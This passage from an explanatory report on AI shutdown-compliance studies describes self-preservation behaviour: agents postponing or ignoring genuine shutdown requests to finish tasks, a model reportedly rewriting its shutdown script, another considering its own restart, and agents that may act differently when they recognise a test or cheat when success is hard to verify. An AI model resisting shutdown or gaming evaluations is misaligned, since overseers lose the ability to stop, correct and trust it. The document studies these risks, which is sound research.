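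Doubt about authority was the most common reason for non-compliance on Terminal-Bench. Most of those cases came from Qwen, and the agent rarely used the check that could have resolved the doubt. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 percent in the first tenth of the recordings to 2.9 percent in the last, largely because it raised fewer doubts about the request.

Other agents knew the request was genuine and still put the task first. Kimi, for example, confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished work was "unsubmitted". On SWE-chat, 60.8 percent of the non-compliant replies came after the agent had successfully checked the request, though in some of these the agent had chosen "postpone" by mistake. In all three settings, non-compliance was lowest when agents were told that the task had been cancelled. A drive to finish would explain this, because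 a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish, but the requests also differed in other ways.

The reasons agents gave for not shutting down may not be the real ones, and on SWE-bench agents gave no reason in about half of the cases. The stated reasons can still suggest fixes. Clearer commands should reduce confusion, and signed commands should reduce doubts about authority, but neither changes what an agent does when it understands a genuine request and prefers to finish its work.

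### Planning ahead and higher stakes

*ShutdownMod* measures what an agent does after it receives a shutdown request. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would get a perfect score if it persuaded its operator never to send one. The coffee robot that called its colleague away to a meeting would pass. Schlatter and colleagues warned their models of the shutdown and gave them a chance to interfere, but only within one short task.

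An agent that stops when asked may still interfere with its shutdown when it is able to. DeepSeek V4 Pro's highest non-compliance rate in the main *ShutdownMod* runs was 8.5 percent, but it interfered with its shutdown in 40 percent of the relevant tests in an audit by Concordia AI, according to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026). *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (IT之家, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model in actual use read about its coming shutdown and considered arranging its own restart, then dropped the idea and warned a researcher about the interruption.

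The goals in both sets of experiments came from the prompt and ended with the task. Neither set tested an agent with a harmful goal acquired in training, or one planning over months. Ladish sees no sign so far that models are scheming over the long term or have developed a drive to survive. He expects that training on longer tasks could change this, because models already cheat more when success is harder to verify, as it is on longer tasks.

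Neither experiment gave agents a reason to think that carrying on would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad expects an urgent warning to make many agents more willing to stop. That may be right, but in *ShutdownMod* an announcement that production systems were down and the agent had to stop often made Qwen less willing to comply. It failed to comply with 27.5 percent of these requests on Terminal-Bench, usually because it doubted that they were real.

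Agents might also behave differently because they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored above 0.9 even before the shutdown request. The SWE-chat sessions scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 with it, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts from real use. This makes SWE-chat the more realistic test, but the scores measure only how the transcripts looked to the judges. Palisade Research says in *Help keep AI under human control* that behavioural experiments mostly prove that a model can act in a certain way under certain conditions. A model that behaves well may share people's values, or it may know that someone is testing it.
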